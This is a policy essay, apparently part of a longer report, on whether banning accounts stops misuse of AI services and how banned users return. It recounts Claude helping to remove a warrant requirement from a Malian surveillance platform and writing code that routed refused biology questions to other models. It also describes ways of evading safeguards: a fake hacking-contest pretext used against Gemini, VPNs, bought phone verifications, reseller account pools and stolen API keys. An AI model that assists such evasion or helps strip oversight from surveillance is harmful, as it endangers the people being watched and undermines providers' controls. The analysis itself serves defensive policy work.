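The proposal that providers give users reasons for a ban is the most contested. Providers can reply that evaders would learn from a detailed explanation what to change. Someone with 50 accounts could try a different wording on each and use the explanations to learn what the detector misses.

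This is a good reason to keep the detection method secret, but not to withhold all explanation. A provider could name the rule and give the date of the conversation without revealing which words triggered the flag. An evader would learn little from this, because the ban already shows that an attempt failed. An innocent security tester could learn enough to write a useful appeal. The provider could still withhold the details when it suspects an organized group or when disclosure would endanger a police investigation.

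Independent appeals would help most with the conflict of interest, since the provider now both investigates the user and judges the appeal. The European Union already gives users of online platforms access to outside dispute settlement after a suspension. Extending this to private conversations would mean showing them to another organization, so the user should have to consent. It would also be expensive, because Anthropic alone received almost 400,000 appeals in six months.

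A provider could reserve outside appeals for the bans that harm users the most, such as those that shut down a business or involve an accusation of planning violence. An outside auditor could also examine a random sample of all bans, with names removed, and publish an estimate of how many were mistaken.

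## Can a service keep a banned user from returning?

A banned user can often open another account with a new email address. Section 512(i) does not expressly require services to keep that person out, but copyright owners asked courts to read such a requirement into the law.

### What courts expected

In 2003, the photo agency Corbis sued Amazon over celebrity pictures that outside vendors were selling on zShops, a part of Amazon's website with about 40 million listings. Amazon closed the accounts of the vendors named in the lawsuit. One of them, a poster seller called Posternow, then opened at least two more accounts under slightly different names. Amazon closed those too when it learned of them.

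In *Corbis Corp. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2004), a federal court in Seattle held that Amazon's policy was not unreasonable just because Posternow, a terminated vendor, had returned. Amazon prohibited terminated vendors from opening new accounts, and Corbis did not claim that Amazon had let Posternow back in on purpose. Corbis also did not suggest a better way to keep Posternow out. It might have suggested comparing payment details, which Amazon presumably had because vendors paid $39.99 to register.

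Four years later, the film producer Io Group made a similar argument against the video host Veoh, which had banned 1,096 users for repeat infringement. Veoh prevented anyone from opening another account with a banned user's email address. To show how little this achieved, Io's vice president got a new email address under a false name and registered with Veoh as "FauxUser99."

The judge in *Io Group, Inc. v. Veoh Networks, Inc.* (2008) rejected this argument because the vice president wasn't a repeat infringer and Io had no evidence that a real one had returned. A "hypothetical possibility" of that happening was not enough. Io wanted Veoh to track users by their real names or IP addresses, but the court said an IP address can't be used to distinguish between family members who share a computer. It also held that section 512(i) does not require any particular method of tracking.

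Io's test showed that a banned user could easily return, but not that anyone had. Io would have struggled to find a returning user, because an outsider usually can't tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Corbis could identify Posternow only because the company kept almost the same name. We can therefore learn very little from these cases about how many terminated users returned.

In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2013), a New York court accepted a similar system. The video host Vimeo closed an account after three valid infringement notices and put the user's email address on a banned list. The record companies objected that the user could sign up with a different address, but they had no evidence that blocking only email addresses was unreasonable.

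The court also considered Vimeo's size. In its early years, Vimeo had no more than 20 full-time employees and received five or fewer notices a month, so staff could identify repeat infringers from memory or old emails. It developed better tools as the number of notices grew. Even so, a manager who helped enforce the policy did not know how to produce a list of banned repeat infringers. The judge found this "troubling" but did not reject the policy because of it.

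Veoh and Vimeo also kept digital fingerprints or lists of removed videos and blocked anyone from uploading the same files again, so a banned user who returned could not repost them. AI providers can block known abuse images this way, but the method does little to stop someone who asks for the same scam in different words.

These rulings protect a service that tries to keep banned users out but misses some, though not one that knowingly lets them back in, as Cox did when it reactivated customers it had terminated.

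An earlier case against the file-sharing service Napster falls between the two. In 2000, the record companies presented expert evidence that Napster could block banned users' IP addresses, and Napster had already blocked some of them. The court decided that a trial was needed on whether Napster had reasonably implemented its policy. A service may therefore have to use an effective tool if it already has one.

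This gives a service an awkward incentive not to build the tool, since it may be legally safer without it. AI providers would find it hard to take advantage of that. They already collect much more information than an email address, so a court that applied the same reasoning would probably expect more of them than of Veoh.

### How services link accounts

A service compares new accounts with banned ones to recognize returning users, but each kind of information it can use has weaknesses.

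| Signal | What may link two accounts | Why it can miss a returning user | Why it can implicate someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | The same email address or phone number | The user supplies new details | Phone companies reassign old numbers, and relatives may share one |
| Payment | The same bank card | Someone else pays | A parent or employer may pay for several people |
| Device | The same computer or phone | The user changes devices | People share computers and buy used phones |
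| Network | The same IP address | The user's address changes or hides their location | A household, campus or café may share one address |
| Behavior | Similar wording, subjects or hours of activity | The user's habits change | Classmates and colleagues may ask about the same things in the same words |

Network location is a particularly weak way to recognize a returning user. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts that the company banned, which probably originated in China and whose users had connected through VPNs. A VPN (virtual private network) sends traffic through another computer, so the provider sees that computer's address instead of the user's. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that members of a pro-Russia operation also used VPNs to get around OpenAI's restrictions.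 Banning everyone who uses a VPN would shut out the many people who use one for work or privacy.

Combining signals helps, because two strangers are less likely to share a payment card and a device than to share a network. But a long list of banned accounts creates more opportunities for coincidence. Suppose the chance that an innocent new user matches any particular banned account is only one in 100 million. If Anthropic compared the new user with all 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, and the matches were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be:

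1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^11,400,000 ≈ 11%

A rule that seems almost infallible when applied to two accounts could therefore reject one in nine innocent newcomers. A provider can reduce this risk by comparing new users only with people it banned for serious misuse, by deleting old records, or by treating a match as a reason to investigate instead of as proof.

### What Wikipedia learned about returning users

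The most detailed data on ban evasion come from Wikipedia, whose volunteers investigate people suspected of running several accounts. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) uses these investigations to identify 8,551 pairs of accounts in which the same person opened the second account after the first was banned. It counts only the first return by each person or group.

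Half of the new accounts appeared within about four days and 20 hours of the ban. Some people waited much longer (the standard deviation was 255 days), so a service that checks for returning users only in the first week would miss many of them.

The new accounts usually didn't last as long, with a median of three and a half days compared with 18 days for the original accounts. The median number of edits also fell, from 15 to six. This suggests that catching people again can limit what they do, even if a ban doesn't keep them away. But 31.8 percent of the new accounts stayed open longer than the old ones. These users tended to swear less than before, so some may have lasted longer partly because they behaved better.

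The study also tested whether software could do some of the investigators' work.

- After a ban, it tried to predict whether the person would return. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one future evader and one other banned user, it ranked the evader as the greater risk 78 percent of the time.
- After a new account's first three edits, it tried to tell returning users from ordinary newcomers, and scored 0.85.
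- When Wikipedia had already identified an account as malicious, the software scored 0.90 at telling whether it belonged to a returning user. It was then very good at picking out that user's earlier account from a list of candidates.

The results improved as the software got more evidence, but none of these scores measures how many innocent people a service would ban. The newcomer test included about 57 innocent pairings for every true one. Returning offenders could be a far smaller share of the people who join a large website, so most alerts could be false.

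All 8,551 pairs also come from people Wikipedia caught twice. The study left out people who returned and behaved well, and it could not include those who returned unnoticed. The unnoticed group could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from the discussion site Reddit suggesting that its moderators had identified only 10 percent of evaders.

Newer research has concentrated on writing style. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) trained a system on more than 12,000 past investigations of people who ran several accounts at once, so that it could learn one person's style quickly from a small sample. For each new case, the system learned from the short comments one suspect left with their edits, then tried to identify the same person's comments from other accounts.

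The specially trained system found about 71 percent of the suspect's comments, but about three in ten of the comments it attributed to the suspect came from somebody else. Without the special training, the same system was wrong about four times in ten. Many of the comments were blank, which made the task harder.

Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the system can't replace human investigators. They warn that it could expose people who have a good reason to keep two accounts, such as an editor who uses a separate one for politically dangerous subjects. They also expect people to use AI to disguise their writing.

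An AI provider has much longer writing samples than Wikipedia's edit comments, so it could probably recognize returning users more accurately. But it would have to profile how every user writes, including the great majority who have never broken a rule. People who discuss an illness or a violent partner under a false name might reasonably object, even if no employee ever reads their conversations.

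### The price of another account

Many services try to make new accounts harder to open by sending a code to the user's phone. This works only if phone numbers are hard to get in bulk, but an underground market sells phone verifications. University of Cambridge researchers track its prices through the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which introduced the index, reports that it covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

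In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

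The real cost is somewhat higher because many purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At 26 cents an attempt and a 21 percent success rate, each successful verification costs about $1.24. The buyer may also lose the account soon afterward.

These prices are mostly for social media and shopping sites, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of an AI account. A phone check may still discourage someone who acted on impulse and doesn't know that verifications are for sale, but it would hardly affect a fraud ring, which could buy 20,000 of them for $5,200 at the average American price.

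Verifications are much more expensive in Japan and Australia, which suggests that governments can raise the price. The University of Cambridge attributes the higher prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Even at the Japanese price, 20,000 verifications would cost about $99,000, which a criminal working alone might not have but a company could easily afford.

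### Networks that replace banned accounts

Companies appear to have used fraudulent accounts on this scale to copy AI models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic says these companies broke its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude.

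Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three. TechInformed reported that none of them had responded publicly by the time it published.

According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access to AI models. These services spread their customers' requests over many accounts, and when Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning one would have removed less than 0.01 percent of them.

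The size of these operations also helped expose them. A single request to analyze data looks harmless, but Anthropic could see variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some shared payment methods and were active on the same schedule. Anthropic also compared technical information about the requests with public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services.

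A banned user who returns with one new account to plan a crime would leave far fewer clues than 20,000 coordinated accounts, so a method that can detect the coordinated accounts may miss that user.

Resellers also make it harder to know whom a ban affects. The service with 20,000 accounts mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of those customers may have thought they were buying access legitimately, while others may have gone to a reseller because Anthropic had banned them. Either way, Anthropic would see the reseller's account and might have no record of the customer behind it.

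Stolen accounts cause the opposite problem, because the provider knows who the customer is but someone else is using the account. The name, payment card and long record of good behavior belong to the victim. If the provider bans the account for misuse, it punishes the victim and may add their details to the list it uses to reject returning offenders. It would do better to lock the account, return it to its owner and cancel any stolen access codes.

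OpenAI has disclosed less about how it finds people who return. After its system missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, OpenAI's O'Leary promised the company would focus on the highest-risk offenders. She did not say which signals the system uses, how many people it catches or how often it links the wrong accounts.

OpenAI could publish how many returning users it finds and how long they kept their new accounts, without revealing how it found them. It could also test the system by having staff open new accounts after a simulated ban, which would be a fairer experiment than the one Io's vice president ran.

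Concentrating on the highest-risk offenders seems right. A provider that tries equally hard to keep out everyone it has banned will waste most of that effort on people who sent spam or signed up from the wrong country, and will wrongly link many more innocent users to banned accounts.

### Should users have to prove who they are?

An identity check could make a ban apply to a person rather than an account. The user typically shows an official document, often to an outside company that compares it with a photograph of their face. If the provider later bans that user, it can refuse anyone who presents the same identity.

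An identity check would stop many people who now return with a new email address. It would also make large networks of accounts more expensive, because each account would need a different identity. But some people would borrow a relative's identity or buy an account that someone else had already verified. *SecuritySnack*, a report by the internet security company DomainTools, describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. An identity check does little about resellers if one verified customer can pass on requests for thousands of others.

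OpenAI has required some API customers to verify their identity before using certain models. In *OpenAI now requires ID verification and won't refund API credits*, an October 2025 forum post, a customer describes buying credits and then learning that using them required giving personal data to an outside company. The customer refused, couldn't get a refund, and decided to move to DeepSeek. The check seemed to apply to GPT-5 but not to the older GPT-4o.

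This is one customer's account, but it shows that people may refuse an identity check for reasons other than hiding misuse. Others can't complete one because they have no suitable document, or because the name or photograph on their document no longer matches them. A check that works well in rich countries may also reject people from other countries because the verification company doesn't recognize their government's documents.

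Wikipedia has chosen not to require real identities. Niverthi and colleagues explain that exposure could threaten some contributors' careers or safety. The risk could be greater with a chatbot, because people tell it about their health, their relationships and their employers' wrongdoing. If a provider stores those conversations with a verified name, a hacker, a government or a dishonest employee could learn who said what.

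A provider could reduce this danger by keeping less information. The verification company could confirm that a person is real and give the provider a code unique to that person, without passing on their name or a copy of their document. The provider could then recognize a banned user by the code. The user would not be completely anonymous, because someone would still need to be able to produce the same code each time that person was verified. The verification company would also become an attractive target for hackers.

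### Vetted access to stronger models

A provider can also let most people use its ordinary models with little identification and reserve the strictest checks for its most dangerous capabilities, an approach usually called vetted access. The provider asks applicants who they are and why they need the model, and may ask for confirmation from an employer or university. A security tester could prove once that their work is legitimate, instead of having to justify each request for attack code to a filter.

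Vetted access therefore addresses a problem that identity checks alone do not. A passport doesn't show whether its holder intends to repair a computer system or break into it. An applicant's employer and past work are better evidence of intent, though not proof.

Special arrangements for certain groups of users work only if the vetting is thorough. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts had most commonly exploited the arrangements it had made to help users in education, security research and startups. It has since strengthened verification for all three groups.

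Stricter vetting will probably exclude more honest people too. A researcher at a famous university can easily supply a reference, but a self-taught security tester or a scientist at a small laboratory in a poorer country may not be able to. Attackers may have equally impressive credentials, especially if they work for a government. Providers could accept other evidence, such as a record of reporting software flaws responsibly, and offer limited access to applicants whose work they can't fully verify.

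An effective identity check also makes mistaken bans worse. At present, an innocent user who loses an account and an appeal can often start again with another email address. If the ban were tied to their passport, they would permanently lose access to the provider's models, and they could lose access to other companies' models if providers shared their ban lists.

Providers should therefore reserve identity-based bans for serious misuse that a human reviewer has confirmed. For lesser violations, they could delete the record after a year or two. This would eventually let spammers return, along with anyone wrongly banned for spamming.

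## Does an account ban stop a determined misuser of AI?

A ban can reduce misuse even if the banned user can return. It may frighten people into following the rules (deterrence), and it may leave a user without a model for a few days (incapacitation). But the user may move to another service or method, and this displacement can cancel out much of the benefit.

### Four kinds of user

The balance between these effects depends on who the user is and how much they want the model's help.

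| User | Deterrence | Incapacitation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious person | Probably strong, because they have little to gain | Rarely needed | Some may put the same question to another chatbot |
| Persistent individual | Weak if a new account is cheap | Perhaps a few days | Likely, to whichever service refuses least |
| Criminal group | Works only if accounts cost more than they earn | Short if the group has spare or stolen accounts | Easy, since many groups already use several models |
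| State-backed team | Very weak | May slow one project | Easy if the team already runs its own copy of a model |

The judgment about curious people is based mostly on copyright research, in which warnings seemed to work best on people with little attachment to piracy. AI companies' threat reports cover the other three groups. Anthropic, for example, banned a person in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce invented political news. The company said it expected more attempts to open accounts and built tools to detect them.

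A provider often can't tell which kind of user it has banned. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, because AI lets one person do work that used to need a team. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to break into at least 14 organizations while targeting European political parties, news media and think tanks.

### What a ban costs the user

A simple model shows when a ban should deter someone who cares only about money. Suppose a new account costs $5 and yields $50 of value a day. If c is the cost of the account, v its value per day and T the number of days before the provider bans it, the user comes out ahead whenever:

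v × T > c

At $50 a day, a $5 account pays for itself in 2.4 hours. A ban after that doesn't deter this user, who can buy another account and still profit. If accounts last three days, each one earns $150, so a new account would have to cost more than $150 to make the user give up. That is far more than the few dollars criminals typically pay for a phone verification.

If each account costs $5 and lasts three days, bans cost the user $1.67 a day, or about 3 percent of the value. The user would probably treat this as an ordinary business expense.

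The ban does more damage if the user needs time to replace the account. If that takes d days, the user's average daily profit is (vT − c) / (T + d), and the user is active for a fraction T / (T + d) of the time.

| Time needed to replace an account | Average daily profit | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48.33 | 100% |
| One day | $36.25 | 75% |
| One week | $14.50 | 30% |

With a week's delay, the user still profits and so has no financial reason to stop. But misuse falls by 70 percent, so a ban can limit what a user is able to do even when it doesn't deter them. A provider may therefore reduce misuse more by making replacement accounts slow to get than by making them slightly more expensive.

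Users can avoid the delay by keeping spare accounts. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

Displacement changes the calculation again. Suppose the user could get $40 of value a day from a free model on their own computer. The banned service is then worth only an extra $10 a day, so a replacement account that lasts three days isn't worth buying if it costs more than $30. This user would be much easier to drive away, and the ban would look like a complete success in the provider's records, but the user would keep 80 percent of the original value.

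### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the work a user may lose with an account, such as saved conversations and custom instructions. Losing it could matter to someone who has spent months refining a project, but organized groups can protect themselves by keeping copies. Anthropic found propaganda operations that stored their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The operators could presumably load the same files into a new account within minutes.

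It also leaves out the risk of being identified. Each new account gives investigators another chance to find a reused payment card, an old email address or a link to a partner. A user who has stayed hidden for a year might reasonably decide that another account isn't worth that risk.

Prosecution could change the result even more. Suppose each account brings a 1 percent chance of an arrest that would cost the user $20,000. The expected cost is $200, so a three-day account would lose $55 on average instead of earning $145. But this deters only users who believe the risk is real, and a state-backed team working from its own country may face almost no risk.

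Bans are less effective against someone who uses stolen accounts. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, and the victims paid for the usage. When a thief can collect keys automatically, each one costs almost nothing.

Finally, a misuser may get much of an AI account's value in a short time. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, criminals went from one stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning their AI account the next morning would have prevented further attacks through it, but the criminals would already have had access to the company's data.

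### A biology platform that came back

The clearest case of a return began in May 2026, when Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

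Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and warned other AI companies and government authorities.

The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists also kept reaching Claude through other companies that had legitimate access. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

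The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to models that refused less often. Before releasing a new version, the operator tested it with questions Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The ban had little lasting effect on the operator's access. Refusals had more effect because they kept Claude from answering the most sensitive questions, but they moved those questions to other companies' models. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, so the case is better evidence about evasion than about weapons.

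### A surveillance system that no longer needed Claude

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform could produce a file on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures.

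Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own computers, where it used locally run models. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban disrupted the design work but not the platform. The ban may still help by making it harder for the consultant to add features or fix faults. But it did little for the people under surveillance, because the system was already running.

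### A propaganda campaign that went ahead anyway

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

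OpenAI then searched the internet and found posts that matched the report. Few people had seen them. The most popular version of one video had four views. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have done more to limit the campaign than anything OpenAI could have done to one ChatGPT account.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It relied partly on DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI banned the user but could not take those models away.

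### Criminal groups and a lawsuit

Anthropic also banned people it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Before the bans, these people had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and had used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

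Anthropic alerted the authorities, other companies and victims. It doesn't say whether the criminals returned or how much they stole afterward, and its report mentions no arrests. The warnings probably helped the victims more than the bans did, since a company that knows a password was stolen can change it.

Microsoft went further against a group it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials to enter Microsoft's AI services, got around the safeguards and resold the access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and won a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the seizure had led members to blame one another.

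Having your real name in a court filing like this one is a more lasting problem than losing an account, because you can buy another account. Still, members' reactions show only that the lawsuit worried them. A fair test of its effect would compare how much stolen access the group sold before and after.

### How representative are these cases?

Providers choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to prefer dramatic ones that end with a successful investigation. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. The accounts in those networks are presumably a tiny share of all the accounts it closed.

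Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. These too are only a subset of Anthropic's bans, and the study classifies attackers' techniques but does not examine what users did after losing their accounts.

The selection of cases in providers' reports could make bans look either more or less effective than they are. Users who give up after one ban don't make interesting case studies, so the reports may exaggerate how persistent banned users are. But the reports also can't include users who return undetected. Providers also rarely follow a case beyond their own service.

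Banned users return often enough to show that returning is practical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, came back and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. The operation had returned to ChatGPT for one task and found other tools for the rest.

### Models that no provider can withdraw

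A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The company can close an account on its own website, but it can't disable downloaded copies.

These models are now capable enough to help attackers. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by November 4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

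| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's decision reduced the score by 9.5 points, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. And an attacker who noticed the difference could download DeepSeek's model instead. One company's restraint therefore does little to prevent displacement unless its competitors also hold back.

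In the summer of 2026, British and American government testers found a considerable gap between the open model Kimi K3 and closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never became able to run code of its choice, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

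The practical gap may be smaller than these results suggest, because the institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can't turn them off. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. K3.1 Pro also performs much better than K3, at least on Moonshot's test.

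Cost still limits who can switch. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal group or government might buy the hardware, but most individuals would have to rent it or use a copy run by another company, which could also ban them. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are generally less capable.

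Many misusers still seem to prefer the leading closed models. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article about the company's research on cyberattacks, most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a private AI built for crime, but it ran on a mix of commercial and open-source tools. Anthropic reports that one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. People wouldn't go to this trouble if downloadable models met all their needs.

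For now, having to move elsewhere after a ban probably makes sophisticated attackers somewhat slower and their work somewhat worse. That effect will shrink if open-weight models keep improving this quickly. It may already be negligible for simple tasks, such as translating scam messages or writing batches of political comments.

### The case for banning people anyway

Even if a banned user returns, the delay can be valuable. A team that spends months designing a weapon may lose time finding new accounts and dividing its work into less suspicious pieces. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, so the ban couldn't end the project. But the group had returned to Claude within hours of a failed rocket test to find out what went wrong, which suggests that it still valued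 the help.

Delay is less useful against criminals who can rob a company in an afternoon. A ban mainly protects their next victim, so the provider needs to block their requests as they come in.

Bans also remove careless offenders, including some serious groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes suspected Chinese hackers who, in at least one case, registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Workers at a scam operation in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." People like this may need several attempts to return without getting caught, and some may not bother.

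An investigation that leads to a ban can also help other companies. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on its service, and Anthropic used the tip to find someone producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) likewise credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian group running investment, romance and gambling scams.

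Providers can also use what they learn to improve their models. Google describes an attacker who got around a refusal by claiming to be in a hacking contest, then used the same excuse for several weeks. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets, and used the case to strengthen Gemini's defenses. The improvement should hinder other people who try that excuse, which makes it more valuable than removing one user.

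### The case against relying on bans

The most obvious objection is that a ban comes after the misuse. The Cambodian scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, according to their own messages, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Closing an account didn't return any money that victims had already sent.

A ban can also keep the provider from seeing what the user does next. If OpenAI had closed the Chinese user's account in mid-October, when ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, it probably wouldn't have seen the later report and might have believed that the refusal had stopped the campaign. Similarly, Anthropic learned more about the biology platform because its operator came back.

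This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify leaving every dangerous account open. The user in China continued to get help with writing reports, and a more dangerous person could get help with something much more harmful. A provider that keeps an account open to investigate should at least restrict what the model will do, set a deadline, and record who approved the decision. Otherwise the provider could use the investigation as an excuse to keep a profitable customer, much as Cox kept subscribers who had run out of warnings.

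Losing sight of a banned user matters most when they move to a downloadable model. Another provider might notice the same behavior and report it, but no company sees how someone uses a model on their own computer. If the user seems likely to hurt people, a referral to the police or a threat assessment team may be the last chance for anyone to act on what the provider knows.

Bans can also give a company false confidence, because its staff can easily count closed accounts but can't easily see the harm that continues elsewhere. When the possible harm is grave, the company should rely more on refusals, limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and warnings to potential victims, because these measures don't depend on keeping a particular person out.

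### What would settle the question

Providers could answer much of this with data they already hold or could collect:

- **Return rate:** the share of banned users who open or use another account within, say, 30, 90 and 365 days.
- **Survival time:** how long each account lasts from its first serious violation to the ban, and whether a user's second and third accounts last less time than the first.
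- **Replacement time:** how long the user goes without access. Together with survival time, this would show how much a ban incapacitates people.
- **Volume of misuse:** whether a returning user does as much harm as before. A scammer who comes back but reaches a tenth as many people has still suffered a serious setback.
- **Price of access:** what criminals pay for working accounts and stolen keys. A lasting rise after a wave of bans would suggest that enforcement had made access scarcer.

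Each provider should publish separate figures for different kinds of misuse, since an average dominated by spammers would reveal little about weapons misuse. If a provider calculates average survival time from banned accounts alone, it leaves out accounts that are still active and so underestimates how long accounts last.

The return rate is the hardest to measure because a provider can't count the returning users it fails to detect. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and their method could help. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 fraudsters and then looks for returning ones in two ways. It finds 200 by their payment details and 150 by their writing style, including 60 found both ways. The payment check therefore found 60 of the 150 people identified by writing style, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all returning users, the total would be 200 / 0.4, or 500.

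The provider would have found only 290 people directly, so a simple count would give a return rate of 29 percent instead of 50. The estimate of 500 assumes the two methods are independent. If both tend to catch the same careless people, the true number is higher.

To measure deterrence, a provider could randomly give people who commit the same minor violation a warning, a one-week suspension or a ban, then compare how often they break the rules again on any account it can link to them. It shouldn't do this with suspected weapon-makers or people planning violence. For those groups, it could compare how long their accounts last and how much misuse occurs before and after it changes its detection methods, although other changes at the same time might affect the result.

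No provider can measure on its own how often banned users move to other AI models. Several providers could send coded identifiers for people they have banned for serious misuse to an independent organization, which would compare them and report only the totals. This would still miss anyone using a downloaded model. The best evidence about those people may come from criminal cases in which investigators examine a suspect's computer and can see which models the suspect used before and after a ban.
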